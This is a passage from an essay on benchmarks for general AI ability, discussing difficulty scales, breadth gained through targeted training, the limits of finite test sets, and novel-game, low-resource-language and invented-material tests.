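The weak point is the choice of difficulty scale. If we rank tasks by how many people fail at them, the proof is very hard and the games are easy, so Sol's results look very uneven. If we rank them by how many AI systems fail, the games of July 2026 were very hard, and Sol looks more consistent. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues acknowledge that the choice of scale now matters a great deal. The human scale seems right for asking whether a machine can take over a person's work, since employers will assume that anyone who can do the hard parts can also do the easy ones.

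### Buying breadth

All four measures are open to an objection that follows from Chollet's account of how developers give a system skill at a game. Developers can give it breadth in the same way, one domain at a time. The method that works for chess should also work for accounting, then for contract law, then for video editing. The resulting system would do well on every test of breadth, but nobody would know how it would handle the next domain.

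The obvious reply is that users need the result, however the model learned to produce it. A client who wants a logo doesn't care whether the model learned design from a hundred examples or a hundred million. People also acquire skills through years of schooling, and we don't consider a surgeon less capable for having needed it.

How a system acquired its skills starts to matter when the work changes. Suppose a market has 1,000 kinds of project. One developer pays to train a system on 400 of them, and another builds a system that learns 400 of them by itself. Both systems score about 40% on a random sample of projects, which accurately reflects what each can do for a client today. Then the market adds 100 new kinds of project. The equal breadth scores don't predict that the first system can do none of these until somebody pays for more training, while the second can soon do about 40.

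It therefore matters how often new kinds of work appear and how much it costs to train a model for them. If a company could prepare a model for any new job in a week, breadth gained through training would be nearly as useful as the ability to learn. The model would still lack knowledge that exists only inside one firm or that nobody has written down.

Epoch AI acknowledges in its *FAQ* that developers can optimise for certain benchmarks, so its index overestimates some models. Hong and colleagues compare this to teaching a student to the SAT. Such practice could explain the poor results on Epoch's own work by having raised the benchmark scores, but real work could also simply be harder. Mazeika and colleagues keep most of the Remote Labor Index's projects private. That prevents memorisation, but a company can still hire animators to produce training data for animation, and it has a good reason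 to do so if it wants to sell better animation.

Breadth that comes from training on many domains may not be entirely separate from general ability. Training on one subject sometimes improves performance in others, as the experiments with games and mathematics showed, though the effect was small in models with normal training. If a developer trained a model on thousands of domains, these improvements might add up to a more general ability. Developers could check by leaving some domains out of training and testing the model on those. Outsiders can't do this because companies don't disclose what they trained on.

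### The museum of everything

Deborah Raji, Emily Bender and colleagues raised a different objection in *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (2021). The title comes from a children's book in which Sesame Street's Grover visits a museum that claims to contain everything in the world. After walking through rooms of oddly assorted objects, he finds a door marked "Everything Else", which leads outside.

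Researchers had come to treat ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs, and GLUE, a set of language tasks, as measures of general vision and language understanding. Raji and colleagues object that no finite set of tasks can represent everything. A benchmark's contents depend on what data was available and what its designers thought of, so a claim of general ability describes performance on a particular and rather arbitrary collection.

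The objection is correct, but a finite sample can still support some claims. An opinion poll of a thousand people can represent a country fairly well because pollsters know what population they are sampling from. For GDPval and the Remote Labor Index, the rough equivalents of that population are a government list of occupations and the categories on a freelance website. Their scores can support a claim such as "this model can do about two-fifths of freelance projects like these". But no list of all possible tasks exists, so nobody can draw a fair sample of them, and neither these scores nor a score on 55 puzzle games can show that a model's intelligence is general.

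### New games by the hundred

*Assessing Adaptive World Models in Machines with Novel Games* (2025), by Lance Ying and colleagues, argues for combining breadth with novelty by testing machines on many unfamiliar games. In their view, people adapt quickly because they build a mental model of how a new situation works and revise it as they go. A test should therefore use games with new rules, not just new pictures, and keep replacing them so that developers can't catch up by training on old ones. The proposal has a lot in common with ARC-AGI-3, and Greg Kamradt of ARC Prize gave feedback on the draft.

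The follow-up, *AI GameStore* (2026), co-written by Hernández-Orallo, is closer to the critics' position. It proposes measuring AI on the full range of games that people design for other people. Language models build new variants of games from the top charts of Apple's App Store and Steam, and people check and correct their work. The first version had 100 games. Seven leading models played short sessions, and on most of the games even the best model scored less than 10% of the human average. The models had particular trouble with games that required memory, planning or working out how the game world behaves.

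These results date from February 2026, when the best models also scored below 1% on ARC-AGI-3. Scores on ARC-AGI-3 rose sharply over the next nine months, so these results are probably a poor guide to current models.

The method of choosing games may remain useful longer than the scores. ARC Prize's designers invented games that met rules they had set, whereas popular games were made for other reasons. Drawing on popular games partly answers Raji and colleagues, since the sample represents something, if only what people enjoy playing on phones and computers. It also makes it harder for a sceptic to dismiss the scores on the grounds that the tasks were chosen because AI fails them.

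But a popular phone game usually resembles a dozen others, and a model that has read about all of them starts with a large advantage. Fully new games avoid this problem but are less representative of anything. Even a hundred games cover a limited range of tasks, because they all have a screen, a few controls and a clear way to win. A developer could also get this kind of breadth by training a model on practice games generated with the same method as the test.

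### Learning something people need

Another approach still requires learning but doesn't use a game. The best-known example is *A Benchmark for Learning to Translate a New Language from One Grammar Book* (2023), in which Garrett Tanzer and colleagues tested models on Kalamang, a language of western New Guinea with fewer than 200 speakers and almost no presence on the internet. The researchers gave the models a linguist's grammar of the language, a word list and a few hundred translated sentences, then asked them to translate new sentences. A person studied the same materials for comparison.

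The score, called chrF, runs from 0 to 100 and measures how many short strings of letters a translation shares with a correct one. The best model scored 44.7 from Kalamang into English and 45.8 from English into Kalamang. The person scored 51.6 and 57.0. In 2024 Google reported that Gemini 1.5 Pro, which could process the whole book at once, translated into Kalamang about as well as the person had.

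This test satisfies both sides of the dispute unusually well. Translation is useful, so the goal isn't arbitrary. But a language with 200 speakers has so little commercial value that no company would have paid to train a model to translate it, and ARC Prize preferred pointless games for the same reason. A natural way to find more tests like this is to look for useful skills that too few people will pay for.

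Seth Aycock and colleagues later found that nearly all of the benefit of giving models the grammar book came from its example sentences, not its explanations of grammar. The models had learned something from a small amount of material, but apparently by imitating examples rather than applying rules, which is a weaker ability than the benchmark's title suggests. Another limitation is that the comparison with human performance is based on one person.

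Programming offers a version that computers can mark automatically. *EsoLang-Bench* (2026) has models solve ordinary programming problems in deliberately awkward languages, such as Brainfuck, which has only eight commands. Models that scored 85 to 95% on standard programming tests scored between 0 and 11%. This is weaker evidence than it looks that their programming skill came from extensive training rather than general ability, because Brainfuck is also hard for experienced programmers. Its commands take a minute to learn, and most of the difficulty lies in using them. A fairer test would use an invented language that is comfortable to write but has unfamiliar rules, and give people and models the same manual and number of attempts.

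*CL-bench* (2026), already one of the 59 benchmarks in Epoch's index, is broader. Experts wrote 500 sets of material that models could not have learned in training, including invented legal systems and manuals for products that don't exist. They also wrote 1,899 tasks that depend on this material. GPT-5.1, the best of the ten models in the first results, solved 23.7%. A task counts as solved only if the answer meets every item on its marking scheme, so a more lenient rule would give a higher figure.

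These tests mostly give the model the information and measure whether it can use it, whereas a player of ARC-AGI-3 has to find the information by acting. A new employee has to do both. One could test both abilities by giving a model and a group of office workers unfamiliar accounting software with an incomplete manual, asking them to close a month's books, and counting their mistakes and the questions they ask. Repeating the test with a dozen kinds of software and in a dozen trades would give scores for both breadth and learning.
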